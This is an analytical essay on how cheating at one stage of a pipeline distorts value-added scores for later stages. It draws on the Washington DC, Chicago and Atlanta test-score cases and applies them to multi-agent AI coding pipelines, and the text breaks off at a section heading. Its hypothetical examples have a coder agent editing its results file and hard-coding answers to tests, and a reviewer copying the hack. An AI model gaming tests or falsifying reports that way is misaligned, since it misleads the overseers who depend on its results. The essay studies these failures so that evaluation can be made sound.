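# When upstream gaming corrupts downstream evaluation of AI agents in multi-stage pipelines

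## Judging a stage by what it was handed

A pipeline is a sequence of stages in which each stage starts from what the previous one produced. Examples include a school system, where a fourth-grade teacher passes pupils on to a fifth-grade teacher, and a team of AI agents in which one plans a task and another carries it out. Evaluators often judge a stage by how much it improved on what it received. This requires measuring the work at the handoff, and the earlier stage can usually influence that measurement. If the earlier stage games it, the evaluator measures the later stage's progress from a false starting point and gives that stage blame or credit it did not earn.

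A dispute in the public schools of Washington, D.C., shows how this can happen and how hard it is to prove.

### The Wysocki case

*When Value-Added Scores Don't Make Sense* (Loewus, 2012) summarises Bill Turque's Washington Post account of Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher in Washington who lost her job in 2011. Classroom observers rated her excellent, and parents and colleagues praised her. But she received a low value-added score, meaning that her pupils did worse on the city's annual test than their earlier results predicted. The low score outweighed her good reviews, and she lost her appeal. More than half of her pupils had come from an elementary school that was under investigation for an unusually high number of erasures on its test sheets. Wysocki said that some children who had scored "advanced" the year before arrived in her class with no reading skills.

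If someone had corrected those children's answer sheets in fourth grade, the city was expecting Wysocki to build on reading skills they did not have. The evidence that someone did is thin. *Closing Memorandum for File 11-000491* (Anderson, 2013), which summarizes a federal inquiry into the city's test scores, includes an interview about how the testing company, CTB/McGraw-Hill, looked for suspicious sheets. Its scanners graded the darkness of every mark from 0 to 15. A mark of five or more counted as an answer, a four counted as an erased answer, and the company ignored anything fainter. Software then counted the wrong-to-right changes in each classroom, and the company flagged classrooms whose count differed from the norm by a set amount. It flagged Washington classrooms in 2008, 2009 and 2010. *Report Confirms Cheating at One D.C. School* (Samuels, 2012) cites USA Today's count that 103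 of the district's schools had flags.

Far fewer cases were confirmed. The test-security firm Caveon reviewed ten schools and found one confirmed case of impropriety and two possible irregularities, NBC Washington reported. The Office of the State Superintendent of Education (OSSE), the city's education agency, then threw out the 2010 scores of three classrooms. The 2010 tests were the baseline for judging Wysocki's last year, but the agency withheld the schools' names, according to The Washington Times (2011). The city's inspector general examined one school in depth, Noyes Education Campus, where a teacher had stood over pupils and silently pointed at wrong answers until they changed them. Willoughby (2013), in *Testimony of Charles J. Willoughby, Inspector General*, told a city council committee that a high erasure count, without specific evidence of impropriety, was not enough to conclude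 that anyone had cheated. He had found too little evidence to justify extending the investigation to other schools. The federal inquiry, which drew on interviews with 48 people, also confirmed only the cheating at Noyes.

Wysocki's two kinds of rating disagreed sharply, her pupils' former school had an erasure count high enough to prompt an investigation, and a teacher at a different school cheated. But nobody has shown that an adult altered the answers of the children she received. It hasn't been ruled out either, because the inspector general never gave their old school the scrutiny Noyes got. The scores themselves are unlikely to settle the question, since Anderson concluded that investigators could no longer determine what the city's actual scores would have been.

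Two witnesses in the federal file described receiving test scores that they came to doubt. A former member of staff at Hearst Elementary School recalled that about 88 percent of a third-grade class had tested as proficient in reading, and about 92 percent in mathematics, before he arrived. Once he knew the pupils, he did not believe those figures, and at the next test neither subject got above 70 percent. (Hearst had earlier received an award of about $168,000 based on the scores of some eighteen pupils.) But the class had only about 26 children, so the fall amounts to five or six pupils, and a different year's intake could account for part of it. The other witness, a teacher at Noyes, had her pupils mark their answers to an internal practice test both in the booklet and on the answer sheet, and she kept the booklets. When some scores came back higher than the children's classwork suggested,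 she compared the two sets of answers for two or three pupils and found more correct answers on the sheets. That is closer to direct evidence of tampering than an erasure count is, but it covers only a few children and a test that did not count toward teachers' value-added scores.

In July 2011, a district spokesman said that the district removed scores from the value-added calculation only where it had confirmed cheating, and it had confirmed one case (Loewus, 2011, *D.C. Update*). Scores from about 100 schools still under investigation stayed in. Teachers who believed that their pupils had arrived with falsely high scores could appeal to the chancellor, but would not get a decision before the new school year began. The district had dismissed 206 teachers for poor performance that month, though Loewus pointed out that very few of them could have both received a value-added score and taught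 pupils from suspect classrooms. Jason Kamras, the official who had designed the evaluation system, stood by Wysocki's final rating. He said that a gap as wide as hers between observations and test results was "quite rare" and did not necessarily mean that anything had gone wrong. In the summer of 2012, the chancellor, Kaya Henderson, welcomed the inspector general's report and declared that "our gains and our losses are real" (DC Public Schools, *Chancellor Henderson Releases Inspector General's Report on Testing Integrity in 2010*, 2012).

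Henderson's statement goes further than an investigation of one school can support. Kamras has a better point. An observer and a test measure different things, one class is a small sample, and a teacher can impress visitors without teaching much reading. An inflated starting score is one of several possible explanations for Wysocki's score. The district's position is weakest in its rule about evidence, which keeps a suspect score until someone proves cheating. That is fair to the fourth-grade teacher, who should not lose a good result over a statistical flag. But the same score also sets the target for the fifth-grade teacher, and if the suspicion is correct, she is held to an inflated target. She also can't easily prove cheating, because the evidence is in another school's answer sheets. The district would have learned more about Wysocki's case from a short reading test in the first week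 of September than it could from any later inquiry into erasures.

### Baselines, value-added and an AI pipeline

The same structure appears when several AI agents build software together. For example, a planner might turn a request into a list of requirements, a coder write a program to meet them, and a reviewer look for faults in the program and repair them. Each agent is one stage, and the point where the coder passes its program to the reviewer is a hand-off. Earlier stages are upstream of later ones, so the coder is upstream of the reviewer and downstream of the planner.

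Suppose that 60 of the evaluator's 100 tests pass when the reviewer receives the program, and 75 pass when the reviewer finishes. The 60 is the reviewer's baseline, the measured level from which the evaluator counts the reviewer's contribution. A stage's value-added is the measured result after that stage minus the result the baseline predicts. If the evaluator assumes that the program would have stayed the same without the reviewer, the baseline predicts 60 and the reviewer's value-added is 15. Those 15 tests are the reviewer's credit, its share of the final result. If the number of passing tests had fallen, the reviewer's share would have been blame.

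The final number of passing tests would be a poor guide here. A second reviewer who received a program that already passed 90 tests and returned it passing 92 would finish well ahead of the first, mostly because of someone else's coding. Schools adopted value-added measures for this reason. OSSE's *Understanding the DC Value-Added Model*, a presentation for teachers and schools, first ranks classrooms by average score, then explains that this ranking ignores where the pupils stood the year before. It goes on to compare each of two classrooms with classes that had the same fourth-grade results as its own pupils. One scored 15 points above the typical result for such classes, and the other scored one point below.

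Plain subtraction is also flawed, because the last ten bugs in a program may be much harder to fix than the first ten. Washington's model dealt with the corresponding problem in schools by predicting each pupil's score from the results of similar pupils across the city. *Measuring School and Teacher Value Added in DC, 2011-2012 School Year* (Isenberg and Hock, 2012) describes the procedure, which had not changed in substance since Wysocki's last year. The model uses a pupil's previous mathematics and reading scores, poverty, disability, command of English and school attendance to estimate how that pupil would have scored with an average Washington teacher. The teacher's value-added score is roughly the average actual score of the class minus the average predicted score. It made up half of the evaluation for teachers who received such a score.

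OSSE works through the case of a fifth-grade teacher with 25 pupils, most of them poor and behind in fourth grade. With an average teacher they would typically score 35, which is their predicted score. They score 40, so the teacher's value-added is 5. If someone had inflated the same pupils' fourth-grade results enough to raise the prediction to 43, the teacher's value-added would be minus 3, even though the pupils still scored 40 and had learned just as much. The teacher would have had trouble spotting this shift, because the prediction depends on data about every pupil in the city and, as OSSE tells teachers, they cannot calculate their own score.

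For an AI agent, the stakes are its reward, the number that a training process uses to adjust its behaviour. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did before a high reward and less likely to repeat what it did before a low one. If the reviewer's reward is its value-added, a false baseline makes that score wrong and also changes how the reviewer handles later programs. A school district that uses value-added scores to award bonuses and dismiss teachers exerts a similar pressure, more slowly.

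### Gaming, honest error and luck

A baseline can be wrong without any misconduct. In a pipeline, gaming means raising a measured result without improving the quality of the work by as much. This definition leaves out motive, which is hard to establish for a teacher and harder for an AI agent.

An honest error can do just as much damage to the person being evaluated. Mathematica Policy Research miscalculated Washington's value-added scores for the 2012–13 school year. Ujifusa (2014), in *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in 'Value Added' Scores*, reported that 22 teachers were rated too low and 22 too high. The district fired one teacher because of the error and then tried to reinstate that teacher. Kamras described the 44 as a small part of a workforce of 4,000, but they were a tenth of the teachers who had value-added scores (Education Week, 2013). Once someone found the mistake, the scores could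 be corrected by rerunning the calculation, because the underlying data were sound.

Test scores also depend on luck, such as whether a child guesses well or has a cold. Isenberg and Hock describe how the model allows for this. It adjusts for chance in the earlier test, using published figures on how consistently pupils score when they take the test twice. It reports no result for a teacher with fewer than 15 pupils, and it pulls a teacher's estimate towards the average when the class is small or hard to predict. These measures work because good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many pupils.

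Errors from gaming do not average out. If a fourth-grade teacher corrects the answer sheets of a whole class, every error raises the scores, so a fifth-grade teacher who receives more of those children gets a worse estimate. The model will even give that estimate more weight, since it comes from more pupils. People also game less when they are being watched. Willoughby reasoned that any improper practices would have diminished once the district's request for an investigation became known. If so, whoever taught the children next would look worse, because the first honest score after several inflated ones makes it seem that the children went backwards that year.

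Mathematica, answering a critic of value-added scores, argued that the district's classroom observations were a safeguard because its leaders would notice if the two measures were consistently at odds. That is a reasonable check on a model that is wrong everywhere, but it gives little protection to a teacher downstream of a single bad school, whose case looks to district leaders like the rare exception that Kamras took it to be.

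### Three routes to a false score

Upstream gaming can affect a downstream score through a false record, work that lacks substance, or a trick that a downstream agent copies. These problems need different remedies, and the differences are easier to see by comparing the three agents.

A false record makes the measurement wrong without changing the work itself. Suppose the coder's program passes 60 tests, but the coder edits the results file to show 90. The reviewer then repairs real faults and brings the program to a genuine 75, but receives a value-added score of minus 15 instead of plus 15. An evaluator who reruns the tests at the hand-off recovers the true score of 60 and can credit the reviewer correctly. Wysocki likewise suspected that the answer sheets had been changed, which would not have affected how well the children could read.

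Hollow work is worse than it looks, even though the record of its test results is accurate. The coder might write a program that recognises 30 of the test questions and returns stored answers to them. Ninety tests do pass, so rerunning them at the hand-off reveals nothing, and the evaluator needs fresh tests that the coder has not seen. The reviewer also has a harder job than it would with a false record, because it must find the stored answers and write the missing parts of the program. Each stored answer it deletes before the replacement works counts against it, so if its reward is value-added, training will teach it to leave the stored answers in place. The equivalent in a school would be a class that spent the spring memorising leaked questions instead of learning to read. The next teacher would inherit both an inflated score and a lost term, and correcting the score would not make up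 for the missed teaching. A much larger scandal, in Atlanta, allowed researchers to examine how far cheating harms the pupils themselves.

Copying the trick has the opposite effect, because the later stage gains from it. Say the reviewer finds the coder's stored answers and, instead of repairing the program, adds ten more for the tests that still fail. The score rises from 90 to 100, and the reviewer gets credit for a ten-test improvement that never happened. Correcting only the baseline makes the error larger, because the reviewer's value-added is then the false 100 minus the coder's genuine 60, or 40. The evaluator has to replace both measurements. Experiments on AI agents have begun to test how readily one agent picks up such hacks from another's work. Where it does, blaming only the coder would leave in place a reviewer that now uses the same trick.

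## How a false baseline moves credit between stages

The harm a false baseline does to the next stage depends on how heavily the evaluator's prediction relies on it. According to Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff (2015), in *Value-Added Modeling*, education researchers borrowed the term "value-added" from the economics of production, where it means the amount by which an article gains in value at each stage. For a school, the simplest version of the calculation fits on one line:

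score after = λ × score before + stage effect + error

The two scores are a pupil's results at the end of this year and last year. The stage effect is the teacher's contribution, and the error covers everything else, including luck on the day. The coefficient λ (lambda) is the number of extra points the evaluator expects this year for each extra point last year. Evaluators estimate it from all the pupils in a city or state together. Koedel and colleagues put its usual value between 0.6 and 0.8, before any correction for noise in the tests. So a pupil who finished ten points ahead of a classmate last year will typically finish six to eight points ahead this year.

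Averaged over a class, the errors roughly cancel, which leaves an estimate of the teacher's effect:

estimated effect = class average after − λ × class average before

If someone upstream adds δ (delta) false points to the earlier scores of a share p of the class, the recorded average earlier score rises by pδ. The children's knowledge hasn't changed, so the average later score stays the same, and the teacher's estimated effect falls by λpδ.

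Researchers usually express such amounts in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. About two-thirds of pupils score within one standard deviation of the average. If half the class arrives with scores inflated by half a standard deviation, and λ is 0.7, the teacher loses 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.175 standard deviations. Half is a plausible share for a class like Wysocki's. The size of the inflation is an assumption that can be tested against the evidence from Atlanta.

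Whether 0.175 is a large loss depends on how much teachers differ. Isenberg and Walsh (2014), in *Measuring Teacher Value Added in DC, 2013-2014 School Year*, estimated the standard deviation of teacher effects in Washington at 3.6 points in mathematics and 1.8 in reading, on a test scored from 0 to 99. Pupils' scores had standard deviations of 15.6 to 17.4 points in mathematics and 11.8 to 15.3 in reading, depending on the grade. Measured in standard deviations of pupils' scores, one standard deviation of teacher effects is therefore 0.21 to 0.23 in mathematics and 0.12 to 0.15 in reading. If teacher effects follow a bell curve, a loss of 0.175 would move an average mathematics teacher down to about the 21st percentile and an average reading teacher to between the 7th and 13th.

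Some evaluators set λ to 1 instead of estimating it, which means they just subtract last year's score from this year's. Koedel and colleagues call this the gain-score model. Here the same false baseline lowers the teacher's rating by 0.25 instead of 0.175, because the evaluator expects the pupils to keep every point they had, including the false ones. With a λ of 0.7, the evaluator expects three-tenths of any lead to fade, so only seven-tenths of the inflation counts against the teacher.

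These calculations treat λ as fixed, which is reasonable if only a few schools cheat. If cheating were common and uneven, last year's scores would predict this year's less well, and the estimated λ would fall. Teachers who inherit inflated scores would then lose a little less credit. But the model would also adjust too little for real differences between classes, so teachers who received strong pupils would get credit for that existing strength.

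### The Washington model in 2013–14

Mathematica's model for Washington adds several refinements to the one-line equation, most of them meant to make it fairer to teachers. None removes a false baseline, and some increase its effect.

The analysts began with the 18,254 pupils in grades 4 to 8 who had a mathematics score from the spring 2014 post-test. They dropped 1,164 who had no mathematics score from the pre-test a year earlier, 253 who had skipped or repeated a grade, and 348 they could not link to an eligible teacher. The table of exclusions has no row for suspect pre-tests, and its footnotes mention only post-tests that the testing company had flagged as incomplete.

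Some suspect scores may have been left out of the model. The Office of the State Superintendent of Education (2014) had commissioned an investigation of the spring 2013 tests, which served as the model's pre-tests. Investigators looked at 45 of the 2,032 groups of pupils who had sat the tests together, and found tampering or academic fraud in four. In March 2014, five months before Mathematica's report, the agency announced that it would invalidate those four groups' results. The invalidated scores may have been treated as missing, which would put those pupils among the 1,164, but Isenberg and Walsh do not say. They also do not describe any special treatment for scores that officials doubted but had not invalidated.

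In the model's predictions for the remaining pupils in grades 4 and 5, each extra point on the mathematics pre-test raised the predicted mathematics score by 0.72 points, and each extra point on the reading pre-test raised it by 0.15. Using both subjects makes the prediction more accurate when both scores are genuine, and reduces the damage if someone tampers with only one. But an adult who corrects a child's answers on both pre-tests raises the mathematics target by 0.87 points for every false point added to each.

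The model also included the average pre-test score of a pupil's classmates, because children may do better when their classmates are stronger, according to Isenberg and Walsh's report on the previous year, *Measuring Teacher Value Added in DC, 2012-2013 School Year* (2014). To separate the classmates' influence from the teacher's, the analysts compared different classes taught by the same teacher. In the 2013–14 mathematics model, each extra point in the classmates' average raised a pupil's target by 0.04 in grades 4 and 5, and by 0.08 in grades 6 to 8.

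A false mathematics score therefore enters the mathematics teacher's evaluation twice. It raises that pupil's target and slightly raises the targets of their classmates, including those whose own scores are genuine. The reasoning about classmates doesn't apply to a false score, because altering a child's answer sheet does not make the child a more able classmate.

Suppose that half of a fifth-grade class arrives with eight false points on each pre-test, which is about half a standard deviation in mathematics and somewhat more in reading. The class's recorded average is then four points too high in both subjects. Washington's published weights give the effect on the mathematics teacher:

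| Route into the mathematics target | Calculation | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils' own mathematics pre-tests | 0.72 × 4 | 2.88 |
| Pupils' own reading pre-tests | 0.15 × 4 | 0.60 |
| Classmates' average in mathematics | 0.04 × 4 | 0.16 |
| Total | | 3.64 |

The total is about one standard deviation of teacher effects in mathematics, enough to take an average teacher to roughly the 16th percentile. (The model also adjusted for how widely the pre-tests in a class were spread. False points can widen or narrow that spread depending on who receives them, so the table leaves it out.)

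The next refinement corrected for luck on the pre-test. Luck weakens the relationship between one year's scores and the next, so the correction uses the test's reliability to raise the estimated λ. With a single pre-test and a reliability of 0.9, for example, a raw λ of 0.65 would become 0.72. The correction is right for uninflated scores, but the higher λ also multiplies the false points. In the earlier example of the half-inflated class, the teacher's loss would rise from 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations.

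The correction does not remove deliberate inflation because, unlike luck, inflation does not average out. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) gives the example of heights on dating websites. Both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, so averaging many profiles still gives the wrong answer.

After the correction, the model applied shrinkage, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. It multiplied each teacher's estimate by σ² / (σ² + s²), where σ is the standard deviation of teacher effects and s is the standard error of that teacher's estimate, a measure of its uncertainty. With σ at 3.6 points and s at 1.8, the multiplier is 0.8, and the mathematics teacher's loss of 3.64 points shrinks to 2.9. But every other estimate with the same uncertainty also shrinks by a fifth, so her rank among those teachers does not change.

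Finally, the district converted the estimates to a scale from 1.0 to 4.0, on which its average teacher received 3.0. This score made up 35 percent of a teacher's evaluation, down from half in Wysocki's time. In reading, any estimate of minus 1.7 points or lower received a 1.0. If half the class had eight false points on both pre-tests, that would lower a fifth-grade reading teacher's estimate by about 3.2 points before shrinkage. Even if shrinkage removed two-fifths of that, a teacher of average ability would receive the lowest score.

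### Two years of pre-tests in Wisconsin

Wisconsin uses a value-added model to judge schools and districts. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Technical Report on the Wisconsin Value-Added Model* (2025), the state's contractor, Education Analytics, predicts a pupil's 2025 score from the pupil's 2024 scores in mathematics and English and, where they exist, the 2023 scores.

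A second year of earlier scores partly protects a school's estimate from a single false score. Fourth-graders have only one earlier year of tests, and last year's mathematics score has a weight of 0.79 in their predicted mathematics score. For sixth-graders that weight is 0.46, because the score from two years back has a weight of 0.37. If half of a school's incoming pupils have a mathematics score inflated by half a standard deviation last year only, the school's estimate falls by 0.20 in grade 4 but only 0.12 in grade 6.

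However, an older score is a useful safeguard only if someone else was responsible for it, and the two earlier scores often come from the same school. The number of public schools in the mathematics data drops from 1,001 in grade 5 to 690 in grade 6, which suggests that many pupils change schools then. Their middle school depends on the elementary school for both the fourth-grade and fifth-grade scores. If the elementary school inflated both by the same amount, the weights add up to 0.83 and the middle school loses 0.21, slightly more than in grade 4.

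Averaging over time has a similar limitation. Wisconsin combines three years of results, with weights of 1.5 for the latest year, 1.25 for the one before and 1 for the oldest, each multiplied by the number of pupils. For a school of constant size, a year with a false baseline makes up 40 percent of the published score at first, then 33 percent, then 27 percent. The error is smaller in any one year but takes three years to disappear. The state also rescales the three-year averages to spread as widely as single-year scores, which restores part of the error. If the elementary school inflates its results every year, averaging does not reduce the error.

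The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction treats measurement error more explicitly than Washington's report does. It corrects for random error in the pre-tests but not in the post-test, on the grounds that a pupil's luck should be unrelated to which school the pupil attends. That argument is sound for luck but fails when a school alters its own pupils' answers, because the error then depends entirely on the school.

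The data include only pupils with a current score, scores in both subjects from the year before, and a full academic year in the same school or district. The report describes no screening for manipulated pre-tests. State officials may remove invalid scores before the contractor receives the file, but any suspect score that got through would count as an ordinary one. The report checks whether schools with high-scoring intakes tend to get high value-added scores, a sign that the model might be favouring them. False baselines lower this correlation because they make a school's intake look strong and its contribution look weak, but a few affected schools among hundreds would barely change it.

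### Credits that add up to the right total

An evaluator of AI agents can use value-added in its older, industrial sense and credit each stage with the change in quality it produces. If V(k) is the measured quality of the work after stage k, and V(0) is the quality before the first stage, then stage k's credit is V(k) − V(k−1). Unlike methods that re-run the pipeline with one agent's work replaced, this needs only one measurement at each hand-off. It is again the gain-score model with λ equal to 1, so an error in V(k) changes the next stage's credit by the full amount of the error.

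When the evaluator adds up the credits of three stages, the middle values cancel:

[V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + [V(3) − V(2)] = V(3) − V(0)

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. It is an attractive property, because the credits always account for exactly the improvement that the whole pipeline made. It also hides errors in the middle. Take the coder that edits its results file to show 90 passing tests instead of 60, and add a third agent that finishes the program after the reviewer:

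| Stage | True result | Recorded result | True credit | Recorded credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 60 | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Reviewer | 75 | 75 | 15 | −15 |
| Finishing agent | 85 | 85 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | | 85 | 85 |

The false record moves 30 tests' worth of credit from the reviewer to the coder and changes nothing else. The credits still add up to 85, the number of tests the finished program passes, so a manager who reruns the tests on that program won't find the error. To find it, the manager would have to retest the program as it stood when the coder handed it over, which is only possible if someone kept a copy.

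An error at the end of the pipeline is easier to catch. If the finishing agent had inflated its own result, no later stage would have offset the error, and rerunning the tests would have exposed it. A check on the final product therefore deters only the last agent from falsifying its record.

Cancellation also affects who has a reason to cheat. If a single agent did all three jobs and training rewarded it for the simple sum of its credits, it would gain nothing from a false result in the middle, because it would lose credit for the same 30 tests at the next step. Splitting the jobs among separate agents and rewarding each for its own improvement can create an incentive to cheat that the single agent would not have.

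In schools the cancellation is incomplete because λ is below 1. A teacher who inflates the scores of half a class by half a standard deviation gains 0.25, while next year's teacher loses 0.175. That leaves 0.075 of credit with no matching loss. Even a teacher who kept the same class for two years would gain overall by inflating the first year's scores and testing honestly in the second.

### Who gains from the error

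Most evaluation systems compare stages with one another. Washington's model set the average teacher's score to zero, so an error that lowers one teacher's estimate must raise someone else's. If p is the share of a teacher's pupils with inflated baselines, and P is the citywide share, her score changes by −λδ(p − P).

If 5 percent of the city's pupils carry the same false half standard deviation and λ is 0.7, the teacher with half a class of them loses 0.158 instead of 0.175, because the false scores also pull down the city's average. A teacher whose pupils all have honest scores gains 0.018. That gain is tiny, but the effect on ranks can be larger. When an average mathematics teacher drops to the 21st percentile, every teacher whose true rank lies between her old and new ranks moves up one place. Washington had 433 mathematics teachers with value-added estimates in 2013–14, so about 125 would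 overtake her. They have done nothing wrong and cannot know that it happened, and one near a cut-off could receive a bonus or keep a job because of it.

Comparison is harmless when p equals P, because the error in the formula disappears. If two fifth-grade teachers evenly split a fourth-grade class whose scores were inflated by cheating, both look worse than they should against the rest of the city, but comparing them with each other is fair. Likewise, an evaluator can fairly compare several reviewers by giving them identical copies of one program, because a false baseline lowers all their scores by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

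A teacher who receives pupils with inflated scores can also recover her loss by inflating their scores again. To cancel the 0.175, she would need to add half a standard deviation to the scores of 35 percent of the class, or seven pupils in a class of 20. If she altered the scores of all ten pupils who arrived with false ones, she would end up 0.075 above her true value-added and 0.25 above what she would receive for testing honestly. The second gap is larger than a standard deviation of teacher effects in mathematics. These figures show the size of the incentive but don't measure how many teachers would risk their careers by acting on it. If she did inflate the scores, her pupils would go on to the next teacher with the same inflated baseline, and that teacher would face the same choice.

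With plain subtraction, a later stage can avoid a loss just by leaving a false result in place. A reviewer that does no work and leaves the coder's record at 90 earns zero, while one that repairs 29 of the 40 failing tests and reports the true result, 89, earns minus 1.

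## Baselines that read too high: cheating, coaching and lenient marking

Researchers have measured how often baselines are inflated, and by how much, in several school systems. Some of the inflation came from adults changing children's answers. Some came from sympathetic marking or months of practice for one test, which many teachers would not regard as cheating.

### A jump and then a fall in Chicago

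In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt searched for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools. They had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave between 1993 and 2000 on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test with one reading section and three in mathematics. The records covered about 1,000 classrooms per grade each year.

Their first sign of cheating was a large gain that did not last. In one suspect classroom, pupils gained an average of 1.7 grade equivalents in a year, when a typical pupil gains one. The next year their average score fell. An excellent teacher can also produce a big gain, but pupils keep more of what they really learned. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain against others in the same subject, grade and year, on a scale from 0 to 1, and combined the ranks for two years:

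fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class that ranks at 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 1.71 out of a possible 2, while a class that ranks at 0.95 and then 0.50 scores 1.15.

Scores also jump and fall by chance, so the researchers looked for a second sign in the answers themselves. Someone in a hurry will tend to correct the same run of questions on many answer sheets. They ranked classes on four measures:

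- how unlikely the most suspicious block of identical answers was;
- how closely pupils agreed across the whole test;
- whether the agreement was concentrated on certain questions;
- whether pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.

In most classrooms, suspicious answers and large score fluctuations were largely unrelated. But among classes with the most suspicious answers, large fluctuations were far more common than the trend in other classes predicted, and Jacob and Levitt counted the excess as cheating. This let them estimate a rate without proving any single case. Depending on where they drew the line for a suspicious class, the rate was between 1.1 and 2.1 percent on any one section of the test, and between 3.4 and 5.6 percent on at least one of the four. Their summary figure is 4 to 5 percent of classrooms a year.

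The true rate was probably higher. To test the method, they altered real answer sheets. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the method caught it only 4 percent of the time. When they corrected six answers for half the class, enough to inflate the class average by more than half a grade equivalent, the method missed it in more than 40 percent of trials. But it wrongly flagged only 2 percent of simulated good teachers whose pupils made gains of that size.

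In spring 2002 the district let the researchers retest more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows how much pupils had gained, in the test's score units, since the previous spring, first by the official test and then by the retest.

| Classrooms | Reading, official | Reading, retest | Maths, official | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
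| Suspicious answers, large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers, ordinary gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Normal answers, large gains | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| All Chicago classrooms | 14.3 | not tested | 16.9 | not tested |

The retest gives an unusually direct measure of the inflation, because the same children took both tests within weeks. Randomly chosen classrooms also lost 2.3 points on the retest, perhaps because pupils tried less hard. Allowing for that, scores in the classrooms most likely to have cheated were inflated by about 14 points in reading, almost a normal year's progress, and about 8 in mathematics.

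The classrooms with suspicious answers and ordinary gains are more worrying for later teachers. Jacob and Levitt chose them because a weak teacher might have been covering up a poor year, and the retest showed that their pupils had made only about half the usual progress. A district that looked only for surprising jumps in official results would have missed these classrooms. The next teacher would have received pupils who were well behind but whose records showed them on track.

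Jacob and Levitt's method also exposes a problem with value-added scores. They treat a small gain in the second year as a sign that someone cheated in the first, whereas a value-added model attributes it to the second year's teacher. Answer sheets can separate the two explanations, but value-added models don't use them. The fall in scores can also disappear, because pupils may keep their false gains if next year's teachers cheat too, as Jacob and Levitt point out in Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat*.

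Cheating rose in Chicago's low-achieving classrooms after the city raised the stakes of its tests, but it did not change significantly in high-achieving ones. In 1996 the city began putting schools on probation if too few pupils reached the national average in reading, and it soon started holding back pupils in some grades who missed a minimum score. Classes were also about 50 percent more likely to show signs of cheating when their own teacher gave the test. Because inflated baselines were more common in some classrooms than others, comparisons between the teachers these pupils had next are unfair.

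### Altered answers in Atlanta

What happened in Atlanta is much less in doubt. After Georgia officials found extraordinary numbers of erasures on the spring 2009 state tests, investigators examined just over 60 percent of the city's elementary and middle schools in detail. Educators at more than half of those schools confessed to cheating. Some had corrected answer sheets after the test, some had signalled answers during it, and others had taught the questions in advance.

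Sass, Apperson and Bueno (2015), in *The Long-Run Effects of Teacher Cheating on Student Outcomes*, followed the pupils through later years. The state had flagged any classroom whose count of wrong-to-right erasures was more than three standard deviations above the state average, after allowing for class size. In 2009, pupils in flagged classrooms scored about half a standard deviation higher than pupils in unflagged classrooms at the investigated schools, and about half a standard deviation higher than pupils tested at those schools in 2010, when state monitors were present.

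This matches the inflation assumed in the earlier example, where a teacher lost 0.175 standard deviations because half her class had false scores. The Atlanta figure is an average over every child in a flagged classroom, including those whose answers nobody changed. A teacher whose pupils all came from flagged classrooms would therefore have lost twice as much, 0.35 standard deviations. By Washington's figures, that is about one and a half times the standard deviation of teacher effects in mathematics.

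Sass and colleagues estimated which pupils had their answers changed by comparing erasures on the 2009 tests with those from 2013, by which time cheating appeared to have stopped. They counted a pupil's answers as changed if the 2009 answer sheet had more wrong-to-right erasures than 95 percent of pupils had in 2013, which meant more than four in reading or English, or more than five in mathematics. Of the 11,553 pupils in flagged classrooms, 7,064 exceeded the threshold in at least one subject. This count includes some pupils who corrected many of their own answers, and misses any who got the answers before or during the test.

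Teachers were more likely to change the answers of weaker pupils. In the flagged classrooms of 2009, wrong-to-right erasures rose steadily as ability fell, whereas in 2013 weak and strong pupils had similar numbers. Sass and colleagues judged ability by the monitored tests of 2010, so a child who had learned little because of the cheating would also look less able. The bias towards weaker pupils makes it harder to repair a baseline by deleting the false scores. IZA World of Labor's *How manipulating test scores affects school accountability and student achievement* explains that averages stay wrong after the deletion because the remaining pupils are not typical. A district that removed altered scores from the next teacher's evaluation would be judging her mostly on her stronger pupils and giving her no credit for helping the weaker ones.

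It might seem simpler to identify cheated pupils by how far their scores fell once the monitors arrived. Sass and colleagues considered this and rejected it. They wanted to know whether cheating harmed pupils' later results, and they needed the 2010 score, the first honest one, as a measure of each child's ability. Putting both the fall and the 2010 score into one equation gives:

later score = a + b × (2009 score − 2010 score) + c × 2010 score

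Rearranging it gives:

later score = a + b × 2009 score + (c − b) × 2010 score

The supposed effect of cheating, b, is therefore just the weight on the 2009 score. That score still contains some information about ability, because teachers rarely corrected every wrong answer. Of two children with the same 2010 score, the one who did better in 2009 is likely to be somewhat more able and to do better later. Pupils whose scores fell sharply from 2009 to 2010 would then seem to benefit from the cheating. When the researchers tried the calculation, they found a large false benefit of this kind. They also could not look for suspicious jumps in scores, the method used in Chicago, because cheating at some schools may have begun as early as 2001 and many children had no honest earlier score for comparison.

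They relied on erasures instead, and compared the later results of cheated pupils with those of other pupils who had the same 2010 score and similar backgrounds. They made the comparison across all pupils, within schools and within classrooms. Over the next four years, cheated pupils scored 0.06 to 0.14 standard deviations lower in reading and 0.06 to 0.12 lower in English. The reading loss equals a fifth to a half of a year's progress in middle school. In mathematics, children who had been in grades 1 and 2 scored 0.06 to 0.10 lower, but those in grades 3 to 6 showed no consistent effect. Attendance fell by about a day a year at most, and behaviour hardly changed.

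A single test in 2010 measures ability imperfectly, and teachers had picked out weaker pupils, so some of the apparent harm could be a difference in ability that the test missed. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because teachers chose weaker pupils in mathematics too, yet the older children's later mathematics scores were no worse. A follow-up by the same researchers, reported by Education Week (2016), similarly found that among middle-school pupils with ten or more changed answers, mathematics scores recovered in the second year after the scandal, while reading and English scores stayed low.

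The reason pupils fell behind is less clear. The researchers suggest that high scores may have kept struggling children out of summer school and other extra help, or that teachers who could raise a bad score afterwards had less reason to prevent one. Pupils who believed their scores may also have worked less. None of these explanations accounts for the difference between reading and mathematics.

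### Lenient marking in New York and England

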